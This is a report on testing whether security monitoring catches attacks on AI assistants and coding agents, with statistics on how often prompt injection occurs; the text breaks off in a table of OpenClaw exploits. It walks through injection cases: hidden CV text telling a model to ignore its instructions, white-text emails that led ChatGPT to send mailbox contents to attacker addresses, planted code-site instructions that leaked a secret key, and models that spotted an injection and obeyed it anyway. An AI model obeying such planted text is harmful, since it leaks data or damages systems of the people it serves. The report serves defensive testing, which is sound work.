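# Using tabletop exercises and red-team tests to check monitoring of the most common attacks on AI systems

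## What is being checked, and why it takes two kinds of exercise

Security monitoring means recording what computer systems do and searching those records for signs of attack. Organisations check whether it works in two main ways. In a tabletop exercise, the people who would respond to an attack talk through an invented incident together as it unfolds. In a red-team test, an authorised team attacks the organisation's systems, and the defenders then look at what their monitoring picked up.

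Tabletop exercises and red-team tests are older than today's AI, but companies now give AI models access to mail, documents and source code, and an outsider can sometimes steer those models with ordinary written text. In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on such systems. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) advises operators to rehearse how they would detect and contain a compromised system, and to run red-team exercises against it. A security team with limited time has the narrower task of finding out whether its monitoring would notice the attacks the team is most likely to face.

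### The system under attack

An AI-enabled system consists of software in which an AI model reads input and produces output or actions, plus its data, tools and accounts. A chatbot that answers questions about opening hours qualifies. An agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools such as email, search or code execution, usually without a person approving each step.

The example from here on is an invented company with 5,000 staff. Its assistant is an agent that reads staff mail, searches shared documents, sends mail and opens support tickets. The company's developers also use coding agents, which read and change source code and run commands. In their joint guidance, six agencies advise organisations to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Reading staff mail is not such a task, so the assistant already goes beyond what they advise.

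Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise the week's mail from a supplier and to open a ticket for anything unsettled. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the handling of such a request into eight stages. In outline, a client program (the ordinary software around the model) takes the request, looks up which tools are available and passes both to the model. The model may consult stored documents or its memory, and it returns a plan to search the mailbox and then open a ticket. The client runs those tools, sends their results to the model in a final prompt and shows the employee the answer. The middle stages can repeat many times. Since the client makes the tool calls, it is a natural place to record them.

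### Prompt injection

In that example, the supplier's words ended up in the prompt next to the employee's. Prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, exploits this.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, illustrates prompt injection with a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line of text in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has instructed a system they have no access to. This injection is indirect because the instruction arrives in content the model reads. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction to the model. At the example company, anyone who knows an employee's email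 address can get text to the assistant by emailing that employee.

SQL injection, an older attack of the same family in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form, fails once programmers pass commands and data to the database separately. David C argues that language models offer no such separation, because a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Prompt injection may therefore never go away completely, and the practical course is to make it less likely, limit what it can do and log enough to spot it. Zhang and colleagues start from a similar premise, that operators should treat such attacks as normal operating conditions. Detecting injections matters a good deal if some will get through.

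### Techniques, attack paths and the two catalogues

A technique is one kind of attacker action. An attack path is a sequence of techniques that leads from the attacker's first contact to the harm. In one possible path against the assistant, an outsider sends an email containing hidden instructions. The assistant reads the email during a routine task, searches the shared documents for something valuable and mails what it finds to an outside address. Monitoring may catch one of these steps and miss the rest.

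Paths like this are plausible. Zenity Labs, a security research group, describes a case in which an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used workplace assistant, for a vendor's bank details. Copilot gives a fraudulent answer because of text that an outsider injected without needing a compromised account.

Security teams take most of their names for attack techniques from two public catalogues kept by MITRE, an American non-profit that runs government-funded research centres. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems in general, and MITRE (2026) describes it as "grounded in real-world observations". It groups techniques under tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting in or getting data out. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in its Enterprise section, which covers company networks.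 That section also has 703 detection strategies, which describe how to notice attacker behaviour, and 106 data components, which are kinds of record such as file access or a new network connection.

ATLAS is the counterpart for attacks on AI systems. In August 2026 it had 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, according to Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, a security vendor's guide. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) explains that MITRE created it because existing models of attack did not fully capture the paths that AI opens up. ATLAS now changes monthly, so any count is soon out of date. Some of its newer entries come from Zenity, the company behind the Copilot case. They include the last two steps of the path above, which are taking data from the document stores an agent searches and sending data out through the agent's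 own tools.

Describing most real attack paths takes both catalogues. ATT&CK covers a deceptive email and ATLAS covers the injection inside it, though this division is changing, since ATT&CK's October release added AI-focused techniques of its own. The catalogues also give teams a shared vocabulary. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, found that teams without one tend to overlook security risks or treat them as a box to tick. Common names also let teams map a path and look for choke points, which are techniques that many paths pass through. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation* (2026) did this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

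Neither catalogue measures how often attacks occur. MITRE (2023) built ATLAS from observed attacks and realistic red-team demonstrations, so an entry may describe something that only researchers have done. ATLAS now has a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones, which helps, but mature techniques aren't necessarily common. The catalogue may also be incomplete, since the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners caution that existing frameworks may not fully capture attacks specific to agents.

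### From event to containment

Monitoring works in a set order. Suppose the assistant emails a confidential document to an outside address. The system records its own activity, including prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and network connections. These records are called telemetry. A detection rule checks the telemetry for a condition, such as the assistant writing to a domain nobody at the company has ever written to, and raises an alert if the condition is met. An analyst opens the alert, gathers the related records and works out what happened. Someone then contains the attack, perhaps by suspending the assistant's right to send mail.

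When one link fails, the links after it usually fail too. A rule cannot match a record that was never made, and an analyst rarely investigates an attack that triggered no alert. The result of a test attack can therefore be graded by how many links worked before one failed.

| Outcome | What it means | At the example company |
|---|---|---|
| Not recorded | No telemetry of the attack exists | The mail tool keeps no log of what the assistant sends |
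| Recorded | Telemetry exists, but no rule raised an alert | The log holds the message and nobody looks at it |
| Alerted | A rule raised an alert, but nobody has examined it | The alert sits in a queue overnight |
| Investigated | An analyst has examined the alert | The analyst traces the message back to the email with hidden instructions |
| Contained | Someone has stopped the attack from going further | The team suspends the assistant's mail access and deletes the email |

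An attack can also be discovered by luck, without the monitoring, for example when a puzzled employee calls the help desk. Such a discovery is worth recording, but it does not raise the monitoring's score.

The step from "recorded" to "alerted" is harder with agents than with most software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an invented company whose purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems, mail and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's rights to alter contracts and approve payments. No alert fires, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action in them. The same problem can arise elsewhere, because a hijacked agent uses its own account and its usual tools. The agencies add that agents produce very large, often repetitive logs, and that some tools act outside what the organisation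 monitors. Actions by those tools may be "not recorded", however good the alert rules are.

A system can also keep the wrong record. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent searches a mailbox and gets back a message claiming that the previous search failed and asking the agent to delete the "Project" folder to clear the cache. A log of tool calls alone would show a search followed by a deletion, which could be what the user wanted. The text that the search returned reveals the attack, but an analyst can see it only if the system kept it. Zhang and colleagues would also log where each document came from and how recently it changed.

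### Blocking and detecting

Whether a defence stopped the attack is recorded in a separate note, not on the scale, because blocking and detection can each happen without the other. SpecterOps (2026), a security firm, also separates them in its own tests. For each attempt, it asks whether the control stopped it, whether the control alerted on it and whether the system captured relevant telemetry.

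Suppose the example company has a filter that removes suspicious instructions from incoming mail. It catches an attacker's first email and deletes the hidden text, so no harm follows. But if the filter raises no alert, nobody learns of the attempt, and the attacker can reword the message and try again. David C points out that an injection can be rephrased in endless ways to get past a list of forbidden phrases.

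Blocking an attack and only recording it is a worse result than blocking it and raising an alert, even though the attack does no damage that day in either case, because the attacker can try again. Suppose the filter stops each attempt with 98% probability, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts gets through is then 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. These figures are invented, and an attacker who learns from each failure should do better. An alert on the first blocked email would have warned the company before most of those attempts arrived. David C makes the same case for failed tool calls, because attackers will probably have to refine their attack and their failures can expose it early.

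Detection does not replace blocking either. An agent can work faster than people can watch it, so the assistant may have sent the document before an analyst opens the alert. Containment then limits further harm but does not bring the document back.

### What each exercise can establish

The standard American description of a tabletop exercise comes from *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A facilitator presents a scenario and asks the participants about their roles, decisions and coordination. Because they only talk and don't deploy equipment, the exercise shows what they believe they would see and do.

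A tabletop discussion is useful, within limits. At the example company, the analysts might say that an alert would fire as soon as the assistant sent a document to a stranger. The IT manager might then say that the security team would switch the assistant off, while the security team thought this was the IT manager's job. The group can settle who is responsible on the spot, with little effort. It can't settle whether the alert would fire, because that depends on the software, and the participants' confidence is weak evidence of how the software would behave.

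The company needs a red-team test for that. NIST's glossary entry *red team* defines the team as a group authorised to emulate an adversary's capabilities, which also demonstrates what works for the defenders. Testers at the example company would send the email with hidden instructions and see which of the five outcomes follows. In a purple-team test, a more cooperative form, attackers and defenders compare notes after each step. Grance and colleagues use the word "test" only for trials of systems and speak of "exercising" plans, a distinction that fits here too.

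A red-team test gives much firmer evidence than a tabletop exercise, but it covers less. It shows what the systems logged, and which alerts they raised, for the versions of the attack that the team tried that day. A later software update can invalidate the result without anyone noticing, which is why *Practical Purple Teaming*, a handbook from No Starch Press, recommends running tests regularly to check that logs still arrive, alerts still surface and defences still block attacks. Tests also tend to stop before disruptive decisions, such as shutting off an assistant that 5,000 people use or telling customers about a breach. Few companies will do either for practice, but staff can talk through both in a tabletop exercise.

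Neither exercise shows how often an attack will happen. Outsiders may never try an injection on this company even if it succeeds in every test, and a gripping tabletop scenario may be even rarer. The team therefore has to start with counts of attacks observed elsewhere, which it uses to choose a short list of common attack paths, three for the example company. Before either exercise, it writes down what monitoring should show at each step, so that nobody can adjust the predictions to fit the results. It then discusses the paths in a tabletop exercise, tests them with controlled attacks, fixes the gaps in monitoring, and judges whether the coverage is adequate.

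## How often different attacks on AI systems happen, and how far the counts can be trusted

Published figures on how often AI systems are attacked count at least four different things. An attempt is any attack, whether or not it works. A success is an attempt that makes the system do what the attacker wanted. A disclosed vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone, often a researcher who never attacked anyone, has made public. Reported harm is damage that a victim, a journalist or a court has described in public.

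The same attack can produce very different numbers, depending on what is counted. Suppose outsiders send the example company 30 emails with hidden instructions in a month, and the assistant obeys two of them. It mails out a price list in response to one, which nobody notices, and leaks customer records in response to the other, which the company has to announce as a breach. In the same month, a researcher finds the weakness in the assistant's software, and the maker publishes it. That month had 30 attempts, two successes, one disclosed vulnerability and one reported harm. Monitoring has to detect the attempts and successes, but public databases mostly contain vulnerabilities and reported harms.

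### OWASP's ranking and the incidents behind it

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. Its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* ranks risks to software built on large language models (LLMs). OWASP (2026) released the current edition on 3 August 2026.

Earlier editions were based on a vote among security practitioners. For this one, the project also gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI. Its classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, found enough detail in 6,639 of the records (86%) to assign a risk, according to the security company ReversingLabs, which quotes the project's founder, Steve Wilson. The records mix disclosed vulnerabilities with reported harm, and they leave out failed attempts and successful attacks that nobody made public.

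The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident records for one-quarter, because the project's leaders worried that a single noisy year of data would otherwise override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a maker of security-testing software, lists the resulting order and the changes since the 2025 edition.

| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | What goes wrong |
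|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input makes the model behave in ways its developer did not intend |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Confidential data reaches a channel nobody authorised |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The system has more tools, rights or freedom than its task needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A model, dataset or add-on from outside brings a compromise with it |
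| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone corrupts data that the model learns from or retrieves |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, slows the service or lets someone copy the model |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | People or programs act on a wrong answer that looks credible |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Outsiders extract instructions or other material that users should not see |
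| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Attackers exploit the similarity search that picks documents for the model |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

Prompt injection ranks first because practitioners voted for it; on incident records alone, it would have missed the top ten. A weighted average of the two ranks would not have kept it first. It ranked first in the vote and eleventh at best in the records, which averages to 3.5 at best, behind any risk that came second or third in both. The project presumably combined more detailed scores, not ranks, with prompt injection well ahead in the vote.

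Misinformation shows the opposite pattern. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it is near the top in the incident records, the widest gap on the list. Teams testing their monitoring against attackers should use the list with caution, because it ranks risks and some of them need no attacker. For example, a model can give a confident wrong answer to an honest question. Excessive agency, for which the vote and the records both supported a higher rank, is a weakness in how a system is set up. At the example company, this weakness is the assistant's permission to send mail to anyone, which makes a successful injection much more harmful.

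Comparing editions of the OWASP list also takes care, because the categories change. Respan (2026), a vendor of testing tools, reports that the label LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and now means unbounded consumption. It also reports that OWASP widened "system prompt leakage" into "hidden context exposure", and a wider category will include more incidents even if attackers do nothing new.

### Why prompt injection leaves so few public records

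OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection incidents to what it calls a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the report: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If OWASP is right, the low count is no reason to weaken those defenses. But the count would also be low if few attackers attempted prompt injection, and incident records alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

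This explanation doesn't fit sensitive information disclosure well. Teams presumably fight it hard too, yet Infosecurity Magazine reports that practitioners' view of it closely matches the incident evidence. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with Wilson's view, given in remarks to ReversingLabs, that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. Both the explanation and Wilson's view could be right if limits on what a fooled model may do are preventing most of the damage, but the incident counts don't show whether they are.

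Part of the gap may come from what vulnerability databases record. They mostly list flaws in named products, which the maker can usually fix. Prompt injection is a weakness of language models in general, and no patch removes it. An injection against one company's in-house assistant may involve no product that anyone else uses, so it has no obvious place in these databases.

The way incidents are classified could also affect the counts. If a hidden instruction makes the example company's assistant send out customer records, the cause is prompt injection and the result is sensitive information disclosure. The incident is also a case of excessive agency, because the assistant was allowed to write to strangers. Someone who saw only the leaked records would report only the leak, and a classifier reading that report would have no reason to label it prompt injection.

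Victims may also fail to notice an injection, or notice it and not report it. Attackers may not be trying very hard yet, because stolen passwords and deceptive emails still work.

A company can check its own logs for signs of each explanation. If OWASP is right, a well-defended company should find many blocked injections. If attackers are hardly trying, it should find few injections of any kind. If victims are missing injections, a careful search should turn up successful ones that raised no alert.

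Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) gives an outside figure for attempts as a share of prompts. Detections of longer malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of the prompts that the company observed. Check Point considers long payloads typical of injections that arrive in content, so the figure is some evidence that attempts are common, but it is weak evidence without the detector's error rate. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 200 would produce half of that 1% by itself, and a new detection rule or a new group of customers could cause a sudden rise. Much of the report covers criminals who use AI as a tool, which is a separate subject from attacks on AI systems. Anthropic's study of the accounts it banned is not about attacks on AI systems either.

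### Instructions planted on public web pages

Text addressed to AI models on the public web is the easiest part of the problem to measure, because anyone can search for it. In April 2026 Google published the results of searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose monthly snapshots hold 2 to 3 billion pages each. The researchers first searched for common injection phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Google's Gemini model then classified each phrase as either part of the page's normal text or out of place, and people reviewed the results. This filtering was necessary because most results of a simple search are harmless, such as research papers and blog posts that quote injections to explain them.

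The remaining injections included pranks, requests to add context to AI summaries, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI agents away. One site lured AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. Google found only a few injections aimed at stealing data, and they were crude. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no base count, so the increase could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Snapshots also vary in size, and Google did not say whether it corrected for that.

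*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the missing total needed to calculate how common these attacks are. The version revised in November 2026 reports a search for known injection phrases across 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). The researchers found 31,206 matches and confirmed about half of them, 15,387, as injections. Most came from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, where 9,676 pages on only 285 hosts contained at least one injection, or about eight pages in every million. The researchers found the rest through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines.

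They then sorted the injections by apparent purpose. Some have more than one, so the rows add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal data from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, aim unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote or manipulate a reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
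| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Most of the disruptive injections are instructions to produce gibberish, though 157 contain harmful commands, such as one to delete a database table. Many of the others are defensive. For example, a site owner might try to recognise bots by telling any AI that fills in a form to include a certain word. Data theft, probably the example company's main worry, accounts for fewer than one injection in a thousand.

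These totals depend heavily on whether one counts injections or templates. A single template, copied with small changes, accounts for 3,504 injections, or 23% of the total, and 54 templates cover 95%. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint, a security company, also found templates that recur across sites and suspects organised tooling. But people may just be copying each other, and Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination in their own data.

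Planted instructions also last. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. The study therefore measures how much of this text is on the web at a given time. The number of new injections per month, which the study does not give, would be closer to what a security team would want.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes twelve cases from its own telemetry. One page contained instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Another, a scam advertisement for "military glasses", contained hidden text instructing AI ad reviewers to approve it. Unit 42 classed 14.2% of its detections as attempts to destroy data, but it doesn't report how many detections it made or how many pages it searched.

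Unit 42's percentages differ greatly from those of Khodayari and colleagues. In Unit 42's data, 37.8% of the delivery methods were plain visible text, whereas Khodayari's team could confirm only 236 of their 15,387 injections (1.5%) as visible to a human reader. Khodayari's team also searched HTTP headers, the technical information that a web server sends ahead of a page, and found about half of their injections there. A team that collected only page content would have missed that half and reached a very different conclusion about how attackers hide their text.

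### From a planted instruction to an attack

An instruction planted on a web page causes harm only if an agent happens to visit the page, software passes the text to the model, the model obeys, and the agent has a tool that can do what the text asks. According to Khodayari and colleagues, the main targets are crawlers and scrapers, programs that collect web content in bulk, so many of these instructions aren't meant for a company's assistant.

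The same researchers tested how often models follow injected instructions. They picked 100 distinct injections at random, each on a real page, then gave each page to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary. They checked all 5,200 runs by hand and found that the models followed the injection in 81 of them, or 1.6%.

Models complied in 3.9% of runs when software had reduced the page to plain text, which removes the clues that the author had hidden the instruction. The rate was 1.1% when the model received the page's HTML code and 0.2% when it received the server's raw response. Small models reading plain text complied most often, at 8.0%. Some of the low rates make the models look safer than they are, because 25.8% of the raw-response runs ended in an error when the page was too long for the model to process. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway.

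These runs tested only summaries and gave the models no tools to misuse. The researchers caution that complete agents could be more or less susceptible. There is even less evidence of attacks succeeding against working systems. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of an injection like the one in the scam advertisement getting past an ad reviewer in actual use. Help Net Security reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

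Suppose the example company's coding agents read 200,000 web pages a month, picked at random from the web. At eight affected pages per million, they would encounter roughly 1.6 planted instructions a month. At a compliance rate of 1.6%, a model would follow about one every 39 months, and the most likely result would be a garbled answer.

The calculation doesn't work for attacks aimed at the company, which are the ones it most needs to estimate. The company's agents don't read random pages, and an attacker would put the text where they will look, for instance in the documentation of a software package that the company's developers use. The web figures are even less relevant to the mail assistant, because Common Crawl contains no private mail. An estimate for the assistant has to come from the company's own mailboxes.

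### What distorts the counts

The available counts differ in what they measure, what they divide it by and what they miss.

| Source | What it counts | Denominator | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Disclosed vulnerabilities and reported harm | None for attacks or systems in use | Failed attempts and unreported successes |
| Check Point Research | Attempts that its products flagged | Prompts that its products observed | Systems that its products do not watch |
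| Google | Planted instructions | 2 to 3 billion pages a month, with no injection count | Most social media and unusual wording |
| Khodayari and colleagues | Planted instructions | 1.2 billion web addresses | Disguised, non-English and image-based injections |
| Unit 42 | Planted instructions | Not given | Pages outside its telemetry |

A count of attacks can rise because attacks have become more common or because more material was checked, and nobody can tell which without knowing how much was checked. If the example company doubles the number of mailboxes its assistant reads, it should expect about twice as many injected emails even if the risk per email stays the same.

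Some attackers may also be hiding their injections from researchers. A website can show an injection only to visitors that look like AI agents and show harmless text to everyone else, including Common Crawl, so Khodayari and colleagues treat their total as a lower bound. Injections in ordinary, visible English are the easiest to find, and skilled attackers have the most reason to avoid using them, so the counts probably understate careful attacks more than pranks.

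Commercial interest affects what people look for and publish. Palo Alto Networks employs Unit 42's researchers and sells protection against web-based injections. In a September 2026 OWASP announcement, it also describes itself as a contributor to the Top 10. This doesn't make its cases less real, but a vendor has more reason to publish an injected instruction to pay $5,000 than a year of logs with nothing unusual in them.

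These counts go out of date faster than most statistics. If the fivefold rise in two months that Check Point reported is even roughly right, figures from October 2025 are a poor guide to late 2026.

Counts of ordinary cyber attacks have similar problems, even though the security industry has more practice counting them. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* compares 22 public sources of attack statistics from 2022 and 2023, after converting them to one version of the ATT&CK catalogue. It found that 36% of the techniques and 85% of the sub-techniques appeared in none of the sources. Some of these may be rare, but the kind of source also mattered. Companies that run other firms' security or respond to their incidents reported two to three times as many distinct techniques as sources that relied only on automated telemetry or on public information. A plausible reason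 is that investigators follow an intrusion from beginning to end, while a sensor records only what passes it.

Which technique is most common depends on the question. Across all source types, Cyentia found account discovery, in which an attacker lists the accounts on a system, among the three most frequent techniques. The use of valid accounts, in which an attacker uses real credentials, was the most common technique both for getting into systems and for moving between them. The data are too old to settle which techniques are most common today, but they show that a technique's absence from a frequency table is weak evidence that attackers aren't using it.

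### Combining outside counts with a company's own logs

Outside counts can show which attacks exist and what they look like. A team should use its own records to measure how often attacks arrive, because there it knows the total number of inputs. Suppose the example company's assistant reads 400,000 emails from outside each month. The security team can search one month's mail for injection phrases, including text that a human reader would not see, and check every match by hand, since about half the matches in the 1.2-billion-address study were false. If 45 emails match and 20 of those are real attacks, the rate is 20 in 400,000, or 50 per million.

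The team should also count distinct senders and templates, because 20 copies of one message are probably one attacker's work. It should record how many of the 20 reached the model and how many contained instructions that the assistant followed. The team will then have counts of attempts and successes from the same set of emails, which none of the outside sources provides.

A simple formula combines this with an outside figure:

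estimated rate = (k₀ + k) / (n₀ + n)

Here k is the number of injections the team found and n is the number of emails it searched. The team chooses n₀, which is how many of its own emails it thinks the outside figure is worth as evidence, and multiplies it by the outside rate to get k₀. The outside rate of eight per million comes from web pages rather than email, so the team might count it as only 100,000 emails, which makes k₀ equal to 0.8. The estimate is then 20.8 in 500,000, or about 42 per million. The outside figure affects the estimate less as the company searches more of its own mail. Since n₀ is a judgment, the team should write down its choice and check whether a different one would change its priorities.

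A search that finds no injections still puts an upper limit on how common they are. If a search of n emails finds none, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For a month's 400,000 emails, that is 7.5 per million, or three injections. This limit covers only injections that the search would recognise. If the search catches half of all injections, the limit doubles to six a month.

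Some companies have kept no logs of their assistant's activity, but they can often still search what it could have read. The mail server still holds old messages, and many networks keep a list of the web pages their computers have fetched.

Where there is nothing to search, the team should start recording now and use coarse grades in the meantime. For each attack path, it can note whether attackers have carried it out against systems in use, people have only planted or attempted it, or only researchers have shown it to work. Each grade needs a source, a date, and a deadline for replacing it with a count, perhaps three months later. Coarse grades are safer than an invented percentage, which people tend to keep quoting after they have forgotten where it came from.

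## Choosing which attack paths to test

ATT&CK's section on company networks has 227 techniques, and ATLAS adds about a hundred. These techniques combine into far more attack paths than any team could test, and the example company's security team has time for three.

To choose which attack paths to test, the company lists its AI systems and what they can reach, lists techniques that attackers could use against them, and combines the techniques into paths. It then scores the paths, picks a shortlist and sets a date for reviewing the choice.

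### Systems, reach and candidate techniques

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has a guide to threat modelling, the practice of working out in advance how someone might attack a system. In the guide's method, a team first diagrams the system's parts and the data passing between them. The team then marks the parts whose failure would do the most damage and looks for techniques an attacker could use against them.

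At the example company, such a diagram would include the assistant, the coding agents and the access tokens, which are strings of characters that programs present in place of passwords.

| Part | What outsiders can send it | What it can reach | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Email from anyone | Staff mail and shared documents | Send mail, open support tickets |
| Coding agents | Web pages and software packages | Source code and keys saved on developers' computers | Change code, run commands |
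| Access tokens for connected services | Nothing, but outsiders can steal them | The same mail and documents as the assistant | Let whoever holds them read and export data |

Teams can easily forget the tokens, because an attacker who has one doesn't need to fool a model.

Some candidate techniques come from inside the company and others from published reports. In *Prioritization of the Detection Engineering Backlog*, Prager and Leidy (2022), consultants at SpecterOps, give teams that write detection rules an order for working through such techniques. They put known gaps in the organisation's own defences first, followed by attacks that someone has tried on the organisation, attacks reported elsewhere, and new variations found during research. They compare a known gap to an open window, which should worry a homeowner more than a stranger knocking at a locked front door. They also warn that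 whoever does the ranking may favour attacks they have researched themselves.

When choosing tests, the team should change this order by putting suspected gaps ahead of known ones. If the team already knows that the assistant's mail tool keeps no log, a test will only confirm it. The team should repair a known gap first and then test the repair.

Attacks already tried on the company deserve their high ranking. The 20 emails with injected instructions that the team found in one month's mail are better evidence of the attacks this company faces than any outside report.

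### From techniques to paths

"Prompt injection" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify the attacker's goal or which records might show the attack. An attack path specifies both. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends chaining ATLAS techniques for the steps that involve the AI, then using ATT&CK for the surrounding steps, such as misusing stolen credentials.

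A team can also use an attack chain that someone else has worked out. The July 2026 data file of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) links each step of a case study to the next. In one case, researchers sent an email to an inbox connected to ChatGPT, with instructions in white text on a white background or in tiny type. ChatGPT stored some of these instructions in its memory, searched the mailbox, and sent out what it found by opening web addresses that the researchers controlled. Those requests came from OpenAI's servers, so a system that monitored only the victim's own network would not have recorded them.

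In another case in the file, researchers planted instructions in material on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and got a coding agent to reveal a secret key from the environment it was running in. The example company uses both kinds of agent, so both attack chains are worth adapting.

### Scoring by prevalence, choke point and actionability

The best-known public method for ranking techniques is the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Top ATT&CK Techniques*, released in 2022 with a calculator that produces a top ten for a given organisation. According to Microsoft, a partner in the project, techniques are scored on how often attackers use them (prevalence), whether they are choke points, and how much opportunity defenders have to detect or prevent them (actionability).

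The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Top Attack Technique Methodology* gives the arithmetic. For prevalence, each recorded sighting of a technique counts as 1 if it is recent. After a set number of days its weight begins to fall, until it reaches a minimum:

prevalence = w(age of sighting 1) + w(age of sighting 2) + …

The user chooses the numbers. Suppose sightings keep their full weight for 90 days, and the weight then falls linearly to a minimum of 0.1 over the next 180 days. A sighting from last month counts as 1, one from 180 days ago as 0.55, and one from 400 days ago as 0.1.

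A few techniques account for most sightings, so on an ordinary scale from 0 to 1 nearly all the others would score close to 0. The project therefore suggests giving every technique in the top tenth a score of 1. This spreads out the other scores but makes the most common techniques impossible to tell apart by score.

For choke points, the project team read threat reports and counted how many techniques could come directly before a given technique and how many could come after it. Process injection, in which an attacker runs code inside another program, has many of both. Defacing a website has few, since it usually ends the attack. The score combines the two counts:

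choke point = w_b × u(before) + w_a × u(after)

Here, u converts a count to a number between 0 and 1, and the two weights add up to 1. If both weights are 0.5 and any count of ten or more scores 1, a technique with eight predecessors and four successors scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The project calls its counting "highly subjective". It also assumed that nothing follows techniques in ATT&CK's "impact" group, such as destroying data, so the steps that do the damage tend to score low.

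The formula for actionability is the same, except that it counts public detection rules and public security controls. Rules after the first 100 and controls after the first 55 don't raise the score.

The calculator's figures are too old for AI systems. Its prevalence data run from April 2019 to July 2021 and contain 1.1 million sightings of 184 techniques. The calculator covers version 10 of ATT&CK, and MITRE is now on version 20. The newer *Sightings Ecosystem v2.0.0* (2024), from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, ranks the use of command and scripting interpreters first and disguised files second. Its top 15 includes no techniques specific to AI. A team can use the calculator's method but needs its own prevalence data.

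The Center for Threat-Informed Defense acknowledges that flaws in its data carry over into the top ten, which it calls a starting point. In its later work on sightings, the Center adds that software labelled most of the events and nobody checked those labels. Labels can also differ between analysts. When an attacker uses a real account to run a program through PowerShell, a Windows command tool, one analyst may record the use of PowerShell and another the use of the account.

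A further problem for anyone choosing tests is that a lack of public rules lowers a technique's actionability score, even though it is a reason to test the technique when a team wants to find out what its monitoring misses. Rootkits, which hide an attacker's presence deep inside a computer, scored zero because the project found no public rules or controls for them. The project reasoned that effort would achieve more elsewhere, which makes sense for a team deciding which detection rule to write next.

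*A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) comes closer to what such a team needs. It assessed 333 ATT&CK techniques and put a technique in the top tier if ten or more entities had used it, or six or more if ATT&CK listed two or fewer kinds of data for detecting it. Poor visibility therefore raised a technique's priority. The example company similarly scores paths for prevalence and consequence, and when two paths score about the same, it picks the one whose detection it is less sure of.

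### The OpenClaw investigation and maturity ratings

In early 2026, MITRE tried a quicker approach with the open-source agent OpenClaw. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense published the investigation on 9 February, and it covers four cases from the preceding weeks.

| Date | What researchers found or showed | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Hundreds of OpenClaw control panels were open to the internet | Stored credentials and full control of the agent's container, the closed-off environment it runs in |
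| 26 January | A poisoned add-on in a public registry passed 4,000 downloads in an hour | The ability to run code on users' computers |
| 1 February | One click on a crafted link could change the agent's settings | Control of the computer |
| 3 February | Hidden instructions on a web page could take over the agent | Lasting remote control of the agent |

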